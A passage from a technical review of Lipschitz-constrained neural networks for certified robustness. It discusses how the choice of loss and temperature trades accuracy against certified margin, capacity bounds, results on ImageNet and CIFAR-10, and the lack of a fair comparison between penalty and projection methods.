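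They argue that dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. For two classes, the distance to the decision boundary, taken as positive on one side and negative on the other, is also 1-Lipschitz, however complicated the boundary is. A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore restricts the size of the margins, and the loss determines whether small margins are acceptable.

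A small example shows how the loss decides. Suppose ten positive examples lie at x = 1, ten negative ones at x = −1, and one more negative example at x = 1.1, very close to the positives. Train a single 1-Lipschitz score with cross-entropy, after dividing the score by a temperature:

- At a temperature of 1, the best function gives the positives a score of about 0.83. It misclassifies the odd example, and the positives have a certified radius of 0.83.
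- At a temperature of 0.01, the best function gives the positives a score of about 0.06. It classifies all 21 examples correctly, but the positives have a certified radius of only 0.06.

The limit is 1 in both cases. LipNeXt shows a similar effect on ImageNet. The version with 2 billion parameters had an accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both models used the same architecture and the same limit on each layer, and differed only in their training settings, chiefly the target radius.

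This argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it. Plain ReLU networks with a norm limit of 1 per layer cannot even compute |x|. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues cite a newer proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. No such guarantee exists yet for classifiers with many classes.

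Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have limited capacity. They prove that if the capacity is low, the share of training examples with too small a margin cannot be far below the error rate on new data. Their upper bound on capacity is proportional to the Lipschitz constant L divided by the required margin, so it is looser for smaller margins. The theorem therefore limits how large the margins can be on most examples but is compatible with high accuracy at small margins.

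Their remedy was a new loss that gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large. On ImageNet, without extra images, this loss alone raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3 to 36.6. Replacing the convolutions with BRO layers then added only 0.5 points. The choice of loss probably also explains much of AOL Large's result in the CIFAR-10 table, where it has the lowest accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks without extra images. When AOL used the same loss as the other layers in the controlled comparison, its accuracy was close to that of the other layers.

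### Penalty and projection have not had a fair test

Apparently, no one has published an experiment that compares a penalty with a projection using the same architecture, computing budget and proven bounds for certification. Gouk and colleagues compared a penalty with rescaling, but measured only accuracy on unaltered images. Lai and colleagues measured certified accuracy in a controlled test, but they compared a bound in the loss with layers that meet the limit by construction.

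Kuang and colleagues came closest to testing a penalty at matched Lipschitz bounds. They trained MNIST classifiers under ten limits between 10 and 100, using either an adjustable penalty on the product of the layers' norms or layers that meet the limit by construction. At a limit of 10, a penalized ReLU network had a training loss of 0.0033, about eleven times that of a CPL network, but at a limit of 100, the penalized network's loss was about a twentieth of the CPL network's. Without extra images, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit.

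This suggests that a penalty works worst when the limit is tight, which is also when certificates are useful. However, the architectures differed, the averages for the penalized networks excluded every step that broke the limit, and the experiment did not measure certified accuracy. A fair test would also have to count the training runs used to find a penalty coefficient, because a projection has a limit to set but no coefficient to tune.
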